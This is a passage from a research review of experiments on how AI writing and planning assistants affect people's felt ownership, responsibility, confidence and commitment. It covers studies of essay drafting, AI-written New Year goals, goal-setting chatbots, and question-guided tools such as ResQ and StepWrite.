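People who do not feel that a text is theirs may also feel less responsible for it. In *Delegated Minds* (Rose, Coors and Weinmann, 2026), 138 people completed a writing task either alone or with a GPT-based assistant. Those with the assistant reported less control, self-investment and knowledge of the text, which are the three routes to psychological ownership. They also reported less "self-congruity", meaning that the text matched their self-image less well. These reductions were associated with lower ownership, which fully mediated the assistant's negative effect on felt responsibility.

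"Fully mediated" means that the analysis found no reliable direct effect of the assistant on responsibility after accounting for ownership. With 138 people, the study could have missed a modest direct effect. As in the mediation analysis by Chi and colleagues, the link between ownership and the outcome is only a correlation. People might feel that the text is not theirs because they have already decided that mistakes are the AI's fault. Questionnaire wording can also add to the link, since some ownership scales include an item about responsibility.

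Li and colleagues asked whether people would take responsibility if critics found specific faults in their text. People who wrote an essay from an AI draft were less willing than unaided writers to take responsibility for deceptive content, invasion of privacy or bias. Those who wrote a story from an AI draft were less willing to take responsibility for deceptive content. The criticism was hypothetical, so participants risked nothing by disclaiming the text, and they might answer differently if a manager brought them a real complaint.

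This complicates Bjerre's definition of an author as someone who can answer for the work. A person may understand an AI-drafted report well enough to defend every line and still not feel obliged to do so.

### Confidence and trust during a session

Ratings taken at the end of a task do not show when the loss of felt authorship begins. *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) followed 302 people who had 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words with a chatbot running GPT-4.1. Before each new message to the chatbot, the software locked the editor until the writer had rated, on seven-point scales, their confidence in completing the task alone and their trust in the AI's support.

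With each message, confidence fell by an average of 0.115 points and trust rose by 0.111. People sent between four and five messages on average, so confidence fell and trust rose by about half a point overall. But the change in confidence varied widely. It stayed roughly stable for 57 per cent of writers, while 28 per cent finished at least two points below where they had started and 11 per cent dropped that far but recovered. The three groups had started with similar levels of confidence, so low initial confidence does not by itself explain who lost it.

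However, writers who lost confidence asked the chatbot to edit their text more often than stable writers did, with requests such as "refine this and polish it up". They were also more likely to follow a request for a draft with a request for edits, and then to ask for more edits. Writers whose confidence recovered asked for feedback more often than those whose confidence kept falling. Writers who ask for feedback still have to decide what to change, but the chatbot usually answers a request for edits with a finished replacement.

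Writers whose confidence stayed stable felt the most ownership, those whose confidence recovered felt less, and those who lost confidence felt the least. The stable group also felt more in control of the writing process than the other two groups. Logs partly supported these findings, showing that, compared with the stable group's essays, those submitted by writers who lost confidence shared more three-word sequences with the chatbot's contributions and were closer to them in meaning.

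Trust did not explain the difference in ownership. Writers whose trust rose felt no more or less ownership than those whose trust was stable. Trust did slow the fall in confidence slightly, by 0.038 points per message for each extra point of trust. But average trust was already 6 out of 7, so even a writer with complete trust is predicted to lose about 0.077 points per message.

Park and colleagues' study does not establish that asking for feedback protects ownership, because everyone had the same chatbot and no one was assigned to ask for feedback or edits. Writers may have asked for comments because they still believed in their draft and thought it worth keeping. The meaning of the confidence question may also have shifted, since someone whose essay is mostly AI prose has good reason to doubt that she could finish it in the same style alone. About a fifth of participants also said that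 the repeated ratings had distracted them or made them more careful about their choices.

Li and colleagues found that people who had used AI to write essays became more confident about future writing. This seems to contradict Park and colleagues' result, but Li and colleagues asked how confident people would be if they could write the same way again, so those who had used AI were rating themselves with AI. Park and colleagues asked about writing alone. A person can reasonably become more confident about writing with a chatbot and less confident about writing without one.

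### Words, ideas, order or effort

The share of words that come from the AI is the easiest explanation to measure. It fits the differences between groups in *From Planning to Revision*, where the writers who credited the AI with the most text felt the least ownership. It fits individuals less well. *Ai.llude* (2024), a small study of a story-writing tool, found only a weak link between more AI text in a story and less ownership. A correlation of −0.3, for example, would leave 91 per cent of the variation in ownership unexplained. Two people with the same proportion of AI words can evidently feel very differently about their stories.

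The effect of the AI's ideas is harder to isolate because they usually come in sentences the AI has written, as in a draft. Gero and colleagues found that more AI ideas and more AI sentences were each associated with less ownership. Planning help could have separated the two, since the AI could contribute ideas while the person wrote all the sentences, but too few people used its suggestions for a strong test. A better experiment would require every writer to use the same AI ideas. Half would put the ideas into sentences themselves, and the other half would receive them already written as sentences.

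Whether the person or the AI writes first also seems to matter. In *Whodunit?* (Sharma and Mehler, 2025), 60 people wrote emails and stories, and those who started the text themselves felt more ownership than those who received an AI draft to work on. Two participants in *PeerPen* felt that they were cleaning up the AI's text instead of writing with its help, and one of them would have preferred to write first and have the AI refine the result. Another participant had done that and was content with it. The researchers concluded that this order matters more than how much of the text the AI writes.

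Wegner's condition that the thought must come first could explain this, since a writer who drafts before consulting the AI forms her own thoughts before she reads the AI's text. But a person who writes first usually ends up with more of her own words in the text. To show that order matters independently, researchers would need to compare texts with equal shares of AI wording. Suppose two people each send a 200-word email in which 100 words come from the AI. One wrote a draft and had the AI extend it, while the other received an AI draft and rewrote half. If the first person still feels more ownership, the proportion of AI words cannot be the reason.

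Effort explains less of the loss of ownership than the IKEA effect would suggest. Dhillon and colleagues found no significant difference in workload between writing alone and writing with either kind of suggestion, but ownership fell with both. Li and colleagues found that people who wrote stories from an AI draft reported about the same mental load as people who wrote them alone, but felt less ownership. Working on the AI's sentences may add less to felt ownership than working on one's own sentences. Workload scales also measure how demanding a task felt, not how much of themselves people put into it.

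Who produces the first complete draft seems to be the best single predictor of felt authorship at present. This is partly because whoever drafts also supplies most of the words, fills the gaps in the outline and goes first, which makes these explanations hard to separate. Broader comparisons have the same problem. In *Between the Spark and the System*, Zwingmann, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) had 400 people do a creative task with an AI that either supported their work or automated it. Ownership was higher with support, but the two versions differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

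### What short, paid essays leave out

Most of these participants wrote a few hundred words on a topic they had not chosen, for readers they would never meet. These low stakes could bias the results in either direction. People may care so little about an assigned essay that they have less ownership to lose, and the loss would then be larger for a eulogy or a thesis chapter. But someone who cares about a text might also work on an AI draft for days and come to know it well, which participants have no reason to do for a 250-word essay, even with a generous time limit.

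Bonuses for quality can also encourage writers to give up control. Park and colleagues doubled the fee for the best tenth of essays, and Dhillon and colleagues paid up to $9 extra for quality. Participants who think the AI writes better than they do then have a financial reason to keep its sentences. These results may therefore apply better to writing for work or school, where many people have similar incentives, than to private letters.

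Attachment to the wider work may also matter. In *Beyond Performance*, a study of 408 people, Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026) reported that using AI lowered ownership and the feeling that work was meaningful, but these effects were weaker among people who were satisfied with their jobs. An online essay on a set topic is not part of the writer's job, and the writer has no history with it. A manager who has written the same monthly report for six years might be glad to hand over the draft, or might feel that the AI had taken over something recognisably hers.

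A single session cannot show how feelings of authorship change with habit. After many AI-drafted letters, a person may stop expecting them to feel like her own, or learn to write the paragraphs she cares about herself. The models also change over time. GPT-3 and GPT-4.1 are far behind the systems people use now, and people have less reason to edit a better draft.

These experiments also provide much more evidence about whether writers feel the text is theirs than about whether they feel managed. In most of them, writers could ignore the AI's suggestions, and none of the systems decided what the writer had to do next. The participants who had to paste in an AI's answer were following the researchers' instructions.

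## Experiments in which AI writes people's goals and plans

A job applicant can feel no connection to her cover letter and still get an interview, because the letter's effect depends on the recruiter who reads it. But a plan to apply for two jobs every Tuesday evening helps only if she follows it. If AI guidance makes the plan feel less like hers, it may therefore also make the plan less useful.

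Chi and colleagues tested this in early 2026 with 470 American adults who had not yet made a New Year's resolution. Everyone first wrote at least 100 words about the past year, including where their time and energy had gone and what had felt rewarding or frustrating. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups. The first group read a short definition of SMART goals, which are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, and wrote three of their own, each 30 to 50 words. For the second group, GPT-5.2 used each person's reflection to write three such goals in the first person, which the person then had to retype word for word.

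The AI-written goals scored higher for quality, but people felt less ownership of them, were less committed to them and acted on fewer of them.

| Measure | Own goals | AI-written goals |
|---|---|---|
| Quality on the SMART criteria (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Psychological ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| "This goal reflects what I truly want" (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
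| Confidence in achieving the goal (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| Expected difficulty (1–7) | 4.66 | 4.09 |
| Clarity to the participant (1–7) | 6.07 | 6.18 |
| Acted on two or more goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The last row covers the 332 people who returned after two weeks, a similar proportion of each group. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the goals' quality, but human raters who judged 90 of the goals found a gap at least as large. The SMART criteria cover only a goal's form, though, so a goal to run five kilometres by 1 April can meet all five and still be wrong for someone who hates running.

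Ownership ratings also varied more than twice as much for AI-written goals as for people's own goals. Some participants evidently felt that the AI's goals were theirs, while others felt almost no ownership.

### Predictions that failed

Participants were less confident of achieving the AI's goals than their own. Chi and colleagues had expected them to be at least as confident, because goal-setting theory holds that a well-structured goal seems more achievable. They had also expected participants to find the AI's goals clearer, but detected no difference, perhaps because participants already found their own goals very clear.

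The third failed prediction was that confidence would fall faster in the AI group over the following two weeks, once people faced the work involved. It fell by 0.39 points in the AI group and by 0.52 among people with their own goals. Commitment fell by only 0.05 in the AI group, compared with 0.41 in the other. Chi and colleagues call this a floor effect, meaning that commitment to the AI's goals was already too low to fall much further. That seems doubtful, since an average of 4.5 on a scale that starts at 1 leaves plenty of room. It is at least as likely that people are keenest on a resolution on the day they write it. The gap in ownership also narrowed, from 2.0 points to 1.6, so a single rating on the first day somewhat exaggerates the lasting difference.

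### Who lost the most

Before the reflection, participants answered eight questions about their general self-efficacy, the belief that one can manage whatever one takes on. AI authorship reduced commitment through lost ownership, and the reduction was larger among people with lower scores. Chi and colleagues estimate it at 1.57 points for people one standard deviation below the average and 1.01 points for people one standard deviation above it.

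The researchers see a paradox here, because people who doubt themselves are the most likely to ask an AI for help. That would concern designers if true, but the experiment did not measure who seeks help, and no participant chose to have an AI write their goals. Self-efficacy also only weakly predicts how any one person will react, since its interaction with authorship explained only a further 1.5 per cent of the variation in ownership.

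### Does lost ownership explain the lost action?

Chi and colleagues conclude that ownership, rather than the quality of the goals, drives motivation. Their evidence is much weaker for action than for feelings. Ownership accounted for only 32 per cent of the effect of authorship on whether people acted. The loss of ownership cut the odds of acting by about a third (0.41 on a log-odds scale, 95 per cent interval 0.02 to 0.81), but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 2 and 56 per cent.

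Participants rated their ownership two weeks before they reported what they had done, so acting on a goal cannot have raised those ratings. But how well the goal fit the participant's life could have influenced both ownership and action. Suppose one man writes in his reflection that he loved taking his daughter swimming, and the AI gives him the goal of swimming every Saturday. He will probably say the goal is his, and he will act on it because he was going to the pool anyway. Another man complains about overtime, and the AI tells him to leave the office by half past five, which his manager would never allow. He disowns the goal and does nothing about it.

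The reflection asked about the past year, not what people wanted from the next one, so GPT-5.2 had to guess, and there was a real risk that its goals would fit poorly. The experiment therefore changed both who chose the goals and who worded them. Chi and colleagues treat the lower ratings for "what I truly want" as a result of lost ownership, but it is just as plausible that people felt less ownership because they did not want what the goals described. A third group could have separated the effects of choosing and wording by having people jot down their own goals in a few words ("see my brother more", "pay off the card") and the AI turn these notes into SMART goals.

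Memory might also account for the unexplained part. Before seeing their goals again, participants wrote down what they remembered of them, and those who had written their own recalled both the topics and the details more accurately. Forgetting a goal would count as a lack of intimate knowledge in the theory of ownership, but it could also directly prevent people from acting on the goal, whatever they feel about it.

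Participants reported whether they had taken at least one concrete action towards each goal and, if so, described it. The description makes a careless "yes" less likely, but nobody checked it. People may be more embarrassed to admit neglecting a goal they wrote themselves than one a machine wrote for them. The AI's goals were also more specific, which may have made participants stricter about what counted as an action. A lunchtime walk is an action towards "getting fitter" but arguably not towards running three times a week. However, participants expected their own goals to be harder, so they did not act on them more simply because they had chosen easier ones.

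### What retyping does to the result

Chi and colleagues had the AI group retype its AI-written goals so that both groups typed a similar amount. They argue that this works against their hypothesis, because typing a goal takes some effort and makes it more familiar, whereas many apps ask only for a click on "accept". If people still feel little ownership after copying out 100 words or more, skipping the typing cannot explain the loss.

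That argument is sound but incomplete, because copying is itself an odd task. The software compared each typed word with the original, so participants who disliked a goal could not soften, correct or replace it. They had to type "I will" before a promise they had not made. This is closer to writing lines at school than to using a planning app, and the annoyance may have lowered all of their ratings. Such annoyance would belong to the complaint "I was being managed", but it would show up on the ownership scale as "not mine".

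Real planning tools usually let people edit a suggestion or ask for another. Judging by the experiments with postcards and essays, such tools probably cause a smaller loss of felt authorship than Chi and colleagues found, but the loss could still be substantial.

### When the goals are one's own but the choice is not

An older experiment comes closer to separating the choice of a goal from its wording. Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions*, tested a planning program that chose among users' own goals instead of writing new ones. Users entered at least five goals, broke each into milestones, and estimated what each goal was worth and how long it would take. The program then recommended the goal with the milestone that offered the most value per hour of work. A second group used the same program but received a random goal from their own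 list. A third group named their most important goal for the coming week without the program. The experiment had 259 participants.

People who chose their own goal rated their motivation at a median of 8 out of 10, compared with 6.3 for a goal the program chose and 6 for a random one. They planned to spend a median of eight hours on their goal in the following week, compared with two hours for people with a recommended goal.

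The participants had written every goal on the list, so the AI's wording cannot explain the result. Having someone or something else choose may reduce motivation by itself. The comparison was not quite fair, however, because the third group rated the goal they considered most important, and almost any other goal would have scored lower. The program also tended to choose small tasks that people could finish quickly, which explains at least some of the difference in planned hours. Still, the experiment gives a reason to suspect that some of the loss Chi and colleagues found came from the AI's choice of goals rather than its wording.

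### Chatbots that help people write their own goals

If authorship is what matters, an AI that improves a person's own goal should do less harm than one that writes the goal for them. Schimpf, Maier and colleagues tested five chatbots with 543 people in Britain in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026). Each person set one goal and made an if-then plan, which ties an action to a cue, such as "If I finish work on Tuesday, I will go straight to the pool." Trained raters scored the goals and plans.

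| What the chatbot did | Goal specificity (0–4) | Plan quality (0–4) | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained good goals and plans, then took the answers | 2.15 | 0.85 | 5.87 |
| Led the person through scripted steps | 2.74 | 2.11 | 5.56 |
| Added three tailored examples at each step | 2.63 | 1.79 | 5.52 |
| Followed the steps and asked about anything missing | 3.41 | 3.29 | 5.36 |
| Combined steps, examples and questions | 3.62 | 3.24 | 5.22 |

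The feedback improved quality the most. When someone's goal had no deadline, for example, the chatbot asked for one and did not move on until the person answered. Adding tailored examples to the scripted steps had no detectable effect on quality. None of the chatbots increased commitment, and people who used the most elaborate one had weaker intentions to act than people who had filled in what was essentially a form (Cohen's d of about 0.5).

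Intention fell even though people stated their own goals, so AI authorship cannot be the only thing that weakens motivation. Schimpf and colleagues suggest two explanations. Working out the details may show people how much effort a goal will take, or the chatbot's persistent questions may reduce their autonomy. Under the first explanation, the drop could be useful, because someone who learns that training for a marathon means running four times a week can give up the idea before putting effort into it.

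The first explanation does not fit the experiment by Chi and colleagues well, because people there expected the AI's more specific goals to be easier than their own. The way Schimpf and colleagues measured intention also matters, because they asked participants whether they intended to carry out the action they had planned. Participants with good plans were therefore agreeing to something more specific, a particular action at a particular time, than those with vague plans. The researchers did not measure ownership or what people did afterwards, so the better plans may have led to more action despite the weaker intentions.

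A second experiment did include a follow-up. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, asked employed adults to set three goals for the coming month. One group did so without help. Another first answered written questions about their work, what energised them and what mattered most. The third discussed similar topics for about 22 minutes with Leon, a career coach running on Claude Sonnet. Leon helped people formulate goals but had instructions to follow the priorities they named. About 40 per cent of the goals in Leon's group were unrelated to careers, compared with 11 to 13 per cent in the other groups.

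After two weeks, people who had talked to Leon rated their progress at 3.45 out of 7, compared with 3.34 for the questionnaire group and 3.02 for the group with no support. Only the difference between Leon and no support was statistically reliable (d = 0.33). The gap between Leon and the questionnaire may be understated. The questionnaire group had to spend at least 20 minutes on the questions, and 53 people gave up during that first session, far more than in the other groups. Those who stayed may have been unusually persistent, which would raise the group's average. The final analysis covered 323 of the 517 people who had started.

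Leon did not make people's goals more "self-concordant", meaning closer to their interests and values and less driven by pressure or guilt. This is unsurprising, because people in all three groups had chosen their own goals. Leon did make people feel more accountable, on survey items such as whether the system would hold them to their goals. Schimpf and colleagues found that this feeling accounted for Leon's small advantage over the questionnaire, although they did not randomize accountability.

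Although people felt answerable to a piece of software, they did not seem to feel managed by it. Self-concordance would have fallen if they had felt pushed into their goals, and it did not. They may have experienced Leon as people experience a personal trainer, whom they pay because it is harder to skip a session when someone is waiting.

### Programmes that people personalise and revise

People can also keep full control of a goal and leave the method to an AI. In *Vibe Interventions*, Ahmed and colleagues asked 300 people to choose between walking more, eating better and spending less time on screens, and to put the goal in their own words. Most participants also picked features, such as reminders or a log, and Claude Sonnet 5 then built a small web app around them. One app represented steps taken after meals as work at a blacksmith's forge.

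All participants answered three questions about what motivated them and how they lived, but the researchers gave the AI only some participants' answers. Separately, they let some participants request up to three revisions. A fifth group received a plain tracking app that was not generated by AI.

Among people who could not revise their app, those whose answers the AI received rated their ownership at 3.49 out of 5, compared with 2.88 for those whose answers it did not receive. Both groups had put the same effort into answering the questions, so the difference came from seeing themselves in the result. The researchers call this "recognition" and suggest that it can produce ownership without the work of authorship. The finding is exploratory, and they did not correct it for multiple comparisons.

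The chance to revise the app had no detectable effect on felt ownership. People who asked for three revisions felt less ownership (2.57) than those who asked for one (3.49), but they had probably started with a worse app. Each request made the AI rebuild the whole app, which took minutes and could remove parts the person liked. One participant preferred the second version to the final one. The experiment is therefore a poor test of ordinary editing, in which a person changes one line of a plan and the rest stays the same.

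The result for personalisation seems to conflict with that of Chi and colleagues, whose AI also used personal information but produced goals that many people did not feel were theirs. This may be because people accept a tailored method for reaching a goal they have chosen more readily than a tailored goal. The two experiments cannot confirm this, because Chi and colleagues had no group with generic AI goals and the ownership scales differed.

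Ahmed and colleagues also don't show that owning the app helps anyone walk more, because they measured intentions at the end of one session and nothing later. In their preregistered comparisons, the AI-built apps did no better than the plain tracker on intentions or any other measure.

### Why ownership may matter more for a plan than for an email

Chi and colleagues argue that an email is finished once it is sent, while writing down a goal is only the start of pursuing it. They add that a goal states who a person wants to become, which few emails do. The first point can be expressed through a plan's expected value, *p* × *v*, where *p* is the chance that the person carries out the plan and *v* is the benefit if they do. An applicant's feelings about a letter no longer affect *p* once she has sent it, but a lower sense of ownership over a plan may reduce *p*. Better wording then helps only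 if it raises *v* or *p* enough to compensate.

In the New Year experiment, people acted on an average of 1.95 of their own three goals but only 1.43 of the AI's. To make up the difference, acting on an AI-written goal would have had to do about 36 per cent more good than acting on their own. A better-structured goal could lead to more effective action, but a SMART score does not measure how effective the action is.

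A serious objection to the whole argument is that people can carry out a plan without having written it. Ahmed and colleagues cite research from 1988 which found that people perform about equally well on goals they set themselves and goals that others assign, provided the goals are equally difficult. Employees meet sales targets they had no part in setting, and patients do exercises that a physiotherapist chose.

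But a manager or physiotherapist usually explains the goal, checks on progress and has some authority. In the experiment by Chi and colleagues, the goals came without an explanation and people faced no consequences for ignoring them. Ownership may matter most when nothing else keeps a person going. If so, a weekly call from a friend or coach should shrink the gap between self-written and AI-written goals. Leon's effect on accountability gives some reason to expect this, and a direct test would be inexpensive.

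The distinction between texts and plans is also not sharp. Some texts still depend on their authors after they are written. A student has to defend her thesis, and a best man has to deliver his speech with some conviction. Some plans require very little of the people who use them. A writer is done with an essay outline within the hour, a packing list needs no commitment, and when an AI agent carries out the plan itself, the user may only have to approve it. The argument applies most strongly to plans that a person must carry out over weeks without supervision, such as plans for finding a job, getting fit or paying off a debt.

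## Experiments in which AI leads the user through questions or fixed steps

Some systems choose only the questions and their order, and leave the content to the user. The applicant who answered twelve fixed questions about her career used one, and she resented the process even though she wrote every word of the letter. Experiments with such systems are therefore the most likely to find people who feel that the system is leading them. In practice, most of these systems also write the final text, so a participant may object to the questions, the text or both.

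### Replying to an email by answering questions

*Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool called ResQ. An AI model finds each point in an incoming email that needs a response and turns it into a multiple-choice question. If a manager asks an employee to look after the company's equipment, for example, she might see one question about whether she accepts the role and another about whether she can do the annual inventory. She clicks on her answers and chooses the reply's tone and length. She can also add an option if none fits, or skip any question. The AI then writes a reply, which she can edit before sending.

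In a controlled experiment, 12 people in Japan each replied to 18 formal emails taken from real correspondence. They answered six with ResQ, six by writing their own instructions to an AI and six without AI.

Participants felt the least agency and control with ResQ. Compared with unaided writing, the effect size *r* was 0.88 for both, where 0.5 counts as large. Compared with ordinary prompting, it was 0.77 for agency and 0.56 for control. Participants also agreed closely. Kendall's W, which equals 1 when everyone ranks the options in the same order, was 0.95 for agency and 0.89 for control. Twelve people are too few to establish the size of the loss, but there is little doubt that agency and control were lower with ResQ.

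These ratings are better evidence that participants felt the reply was not their own than that they felt managed. The agency item was about whether participants felt they had written the reply, and someone who clicked on a few options can truthfully say no without feeling managed. The control item was about the content of the reply, not about which questions were asked or in what order.

In return, participants reported a lower workload with ResQ than with unaided writing (Cohen's d = 1.12) or prompting (d = 0.81), and they were more satisfied with how the task had gone. They also produced more text per second (d = 1.38 and 0.65, respectively), but that measure counts every character in the reply, including the AI's, so a longer email raises the score even if it takes just as long to write. Eighteen evaluators rated the ResQ replies higher than the unaided ones (d = 1.21), but there was no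 detectable difference between their ratings of ResQ and prompted replies. Someone who already prompts an AI for emails would give up some agency for convenience by switching to ResQ, with no clear gain in quality.

Participants felt more distant from the recipient when using ResQ than when writing alone. One had "barely thought about the counterpart" while selecting options. Some said they would use the tool only when they were short of time or the email was unimportant.

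In a second study, nine people used ResQ with their own Gmail accounts for five days. Miura and colleagues analysed the interviews with the eight who had used it for formal emails, and only three reported less agency and control. One had gone from feeling like an author to feeling like an editor, another compared the process to an assembly line, and the third had sent expressions she would not normally use. The other five felt no change, which they explained by saying that the emails concerned their own affairs, that they had checked the drafts carefully or that they had replaced words that did not sound like them.

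The loss may have been less common in the second study because the emails were real. In the controlled experiment, participants played a role in someone else's correspondence, and the researchers gave them details such as a schedule. They had little to contribute apart from the wording, which ResQ took over. People writing to their own professor have knowledge and intentions that a questionnaire doesn't supply. But the second study had no comparison with other ways of writing, and with only eight participants, the proportion could easily have been different.

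The student who mentioned the assembly line began answering long emails immediately instead of putting them off, and people gave her more work as a result. When her professor brought up an exchange, she sometimes could not remember what it had been about. She had evidently lost some of the intimate knowledge that helps a text feel like one's own.

### Speaking a text one question at a time

ResQ influenced the design of *StepWrite* (El Alaoui, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a voice tool for people whose hands are busy, but StepWrite had the opposite result when researchers compared it with a chatbot. StepWrite asks a question aloud, bases the next one on the answer and writes the text once it has enough information. Users can skip a question, go back, change an answer or say "finish" to end the questions and get a draft.

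Twenty-five people composed an invitation to friends or family and a reply to a professor about a missing assignment. They did both tasks with StepWrite, Microsoft Word's dictation and ChatGPT's voice mode, while walking or keeping their hands busy with activities such as origami. They then revised each draft at a keyboard.

On a seven-point scale that combined ownership and agency, StepWrite averaged 5.69, dictation 5.04 and ChatGPT 4.75. El Alaoui and colleagues report no significance test for this scale, so chance may account for some of the differences. The combined score also can't show whether ownership, agency or both improved.

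StepWrite beat dictation, which is surprising because people who dictate choose every word. The dictated drafts had long, unpunctuated sentences and recognition errors, and participants made eight or nine corrections to each, compared with one or two for StepWrite. They may have been reluctant to call such a draft their own, or they may have disliked the dictation tool so much that they gave it low ratings on everything. ChatGPT is the more useful comparison because it also produced fluent drafts.

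StepWrite was slower than ChatGPT, averaging 248 seconds against 150 for the invitation and 200 against 168 for the reply. Several participants also found it too thorough. One said it asked for more than they would normally include, another called it "a bit overkill" for confident writers, and a third got annoyed after about five questions and said "finish". A fourth saw no reason to say how many friends they were inviting. Participants wanted "escape hatches", the researchers' term for easier ways to depart from the sequence, such as a place for free notes and a live preview of the draft. Others were glad the questions reminded them of details they would have forgotten.

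Participants heard seven or eight questions per text and skipped about one. Two annotators judged 78 per cent of the questions necessary, because the answers contributed something to the final text. The share of questions people wanted was probably lower. If StepWrite asks about transport and the AI uses the answer to add a sentence about parking, the question counts as necessary even if the user would never have thought to mention parking. Invitations written with StepWrite averaged 87 words, compared with 59 for ChatGPT and 67 for dictation. Some of the extra detail was no doubt useful, but the questions may also have influenced what people decided to say.

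### A professional checklist for negotiators

Ma and colleagues gave their 800 participants a method that humanitarian negotiators use to prepare for talks. Participants represented a fictional food charity that needed a militia commander's permission to enter a refugee camp. They worked from 15 documents totaling almost 7,000 words.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four interfaces. The first had only the documents and a notepad, and the second added an open chatbot. The third also included a worksheet already completed by the AI, organised by the negotiators' method into positions and interests, common ground and conflicts, and possible agreements. In the fourth, the same worksheet started empty, and the AI filled it in from the participant's conversation with the chatbot. Participants could accept or reject later changes to each entry, and the interface showed one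 topic that still needed attention.

| Interface | People | Decision agency (1–7) | Ownership (1–7) | Coverage of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and notes, no AI | 181 | 5.04 | 5.91 | 26.5% |
| Open chatbot | 260 | 5.11 | 5.52 | 28.8% |
| Finished AI analysis | 206 | 5.12 | 5.23 | 29.8% |
| Worksheet filled in from the conversation | 153 | 5.11 | 5.10 | 33.0% |

Coverage, the measure of quality, is the average share of relevant points that participants included in their written answers. Two experienced negotiators drew up the list of relevant points from the documents.

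AI support improved coverage and reduced ownership. Both effects were larger with the two structured interfaces than with the open chatbot, though the additional gain in coverage was only 2.4 percentage points. Filling in the worksheet through conversation took less effort than reading a finished analysis, but the two interfaces did not differ reliably in coverage or ownership. Decision agency was practically the same in all four groups.

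Agency may have stayed level because the structure was optional. Participants could ignore the topic the interface pointed out, and 37 per cent of those with the finished analysis never used the chatbot. Participants also rated their control just after writing their answers without AI. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about systems that require an answer before moving on.

People who used the worksheet had the lowest average ownership of the four, even though they chose what to discuss with the AI and could reject changes. The AI had written most of the worksheet's content, and directing that work did not make people feel that the preparation was theirs.

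More than half of the 1,712 people who entered the study are missing from the analysis, and completion rates ranged from 45 to 55 per cent across the interfaces. If people who disliked an interface were more likely to leave, the results would make it look better than it was.

### Guidance by question compared with guidance by draft

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested a chatbot called Elenchus that only asks questions. It might ask whether the user has considered an objection, but the user has to write the text. Twenty-four people wrote paragraphs of 50 to 80 words with Elenchus and several other interfaces.

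On a single five-point item, ownership averaged 2.00 with an ordinary chatbot, 4.25 with Elenchus and 4.71 when people wrote alone. When people later tried to reproduce their paragraphs from memory, they scored 0.38 out of 1 for paragraphs written with the chatbot, 0.78 for those written with Elenchus and 0.88 for those written alone. Writing a paragraph took about six minutes with Elenchus and about three with the chatbot.

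Participants could ignore Elenchus and write as they would have alone, which would bring the two ownership ratings closer together. Even so, the result suggests that an AI's questions reduce people's sense of ownership only slightly as long as they write the text themselves. As in the essay experiment by Gero, Long and colleagues, most of the loss seems to come from the AI's draft. ResQ writes the email from a person's answers, which is probably the main reason its users lost their sense of having written it.

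That still doesn't explain why StepWrite did better than a chatbot on ownership and agency while ResQ did worse than ordinary prompting, since an AI wrote the text in all four cases. The most plausible reason is how much people contributed in their own words. ResQ's users mostly clicked on options and typed far less than when they wrote prompts. For the invitation, StepWrite's users gave about seven spoken answers of 12 or 13 words each. Their answers totaled nearly 90 words, about the length of the invitation, so the AI could write much of it from phrases they had already used.

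This remains a guess, because the two experiments also differed in language, setting and rating scales. Researchers could test it by asking everyone the same questions and having half answer in their own words and half choose from a list. They could also randomly assign whether the person or the AI writes the final text, to separate the effect of the questions from that of the draft.

How guidance feels also depends on the alternative. *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (2025) compared two AI assistants for office and design software, one that guided people step by step and one that did the whole task. Of 20 participants, 18 felt more in control with the step-by-step guide in a spreadsheet program, and 16 did in a design program. The same guide might well have felt restrictive to someone used to working without help.

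In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025), 267 people used a handbook, ChatGPT or Trucey, an AI coach with five fixed stages, to prepare for a difficult conversation at work. Trucey asks about the boss's personality, gives advice a little at a time and then plays the boss in a rehearsal. Trucey reduced fear the most, but the handbook left people feeling more empowered than either AI did.

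In interviews with 15 people, participants said the handbook gave them more control over their preparation because they could see all the material and work at their own pace. The AI's advice came in pieces that they had to put together. Unlike a handbook reader, who can skip ahead or return to an earlier page, a person in a guided conversation does not know what the next question will be. But the fixed stages cannot fully explain this, because the handbook also beat ChatGPT, which has no fixed stages.

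### Being able to skip questions

ResQ's users could skip any question, but their sense of having written the email still fell sharply. Being able to skip questions may matter more to people who feel managed by the AI.

*StorySage* (2025) offers the most direct evidence on this. It tested an AI interviewer that asks people about their lives and writes their autobiography. Fourteen freelancers used a version that let them decline questions, choose topics for the next session from a menu and edit the text. Another 14 used a simpler version that drew its opening questions from a fixed list and had no topic menu or editor. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for being able to guide the session was two points higher with the first version. One user of the simpler version felt that she was "merely responding to the questions", and another described a rigid set of prompts that continued regardless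 of what he said.

These users supplied all the memories and still felt that the system was leading them. The AI wrote the text in both versions, so who did the writing cannot explain the difference in ratings. However, the higher-rated version also retained more information and was less repetitive, which may have mattered as much as the freedom to skip. Even with that version, one user had to force a change of subject, and another said the tone of the writing did not feel like her.

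Options to skip a question or change an answer also help only if people use them. A politely worded question invites an answer, and to skip it the user has to decide that the system was wrong to ask. Changing an earlier answer can also undo later work. The version of StepWrite that participants tested deleted every question and answer after the changed one, which surprised two of them. The researchers have since changed the software to keep the answers that the correction does not affect.

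### When the user already knows what to say

Questions are most useful to people who don't know what a good answer should contain. One participant with a learning disability said that StepWrite's questions led to more complete answers when they would normally forget key details. By contrast, a user of Elenchus already knew what to argue and wanted supporting information, so they found the stream of questions frustrating.

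Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in the quality of people's preparation. Without AI, coverage rose by 2.6 percentage points with each step up a four-level scale of negotiation experience. With any of the AI interfaces, experience made no detectable difference. The AI may have helped beginners more because it supplied knowledge that experienced people already had. This analysis was exploratory and covered quality rather than ownership. The researchers did not recruit professional negotiators, so few if any took part.

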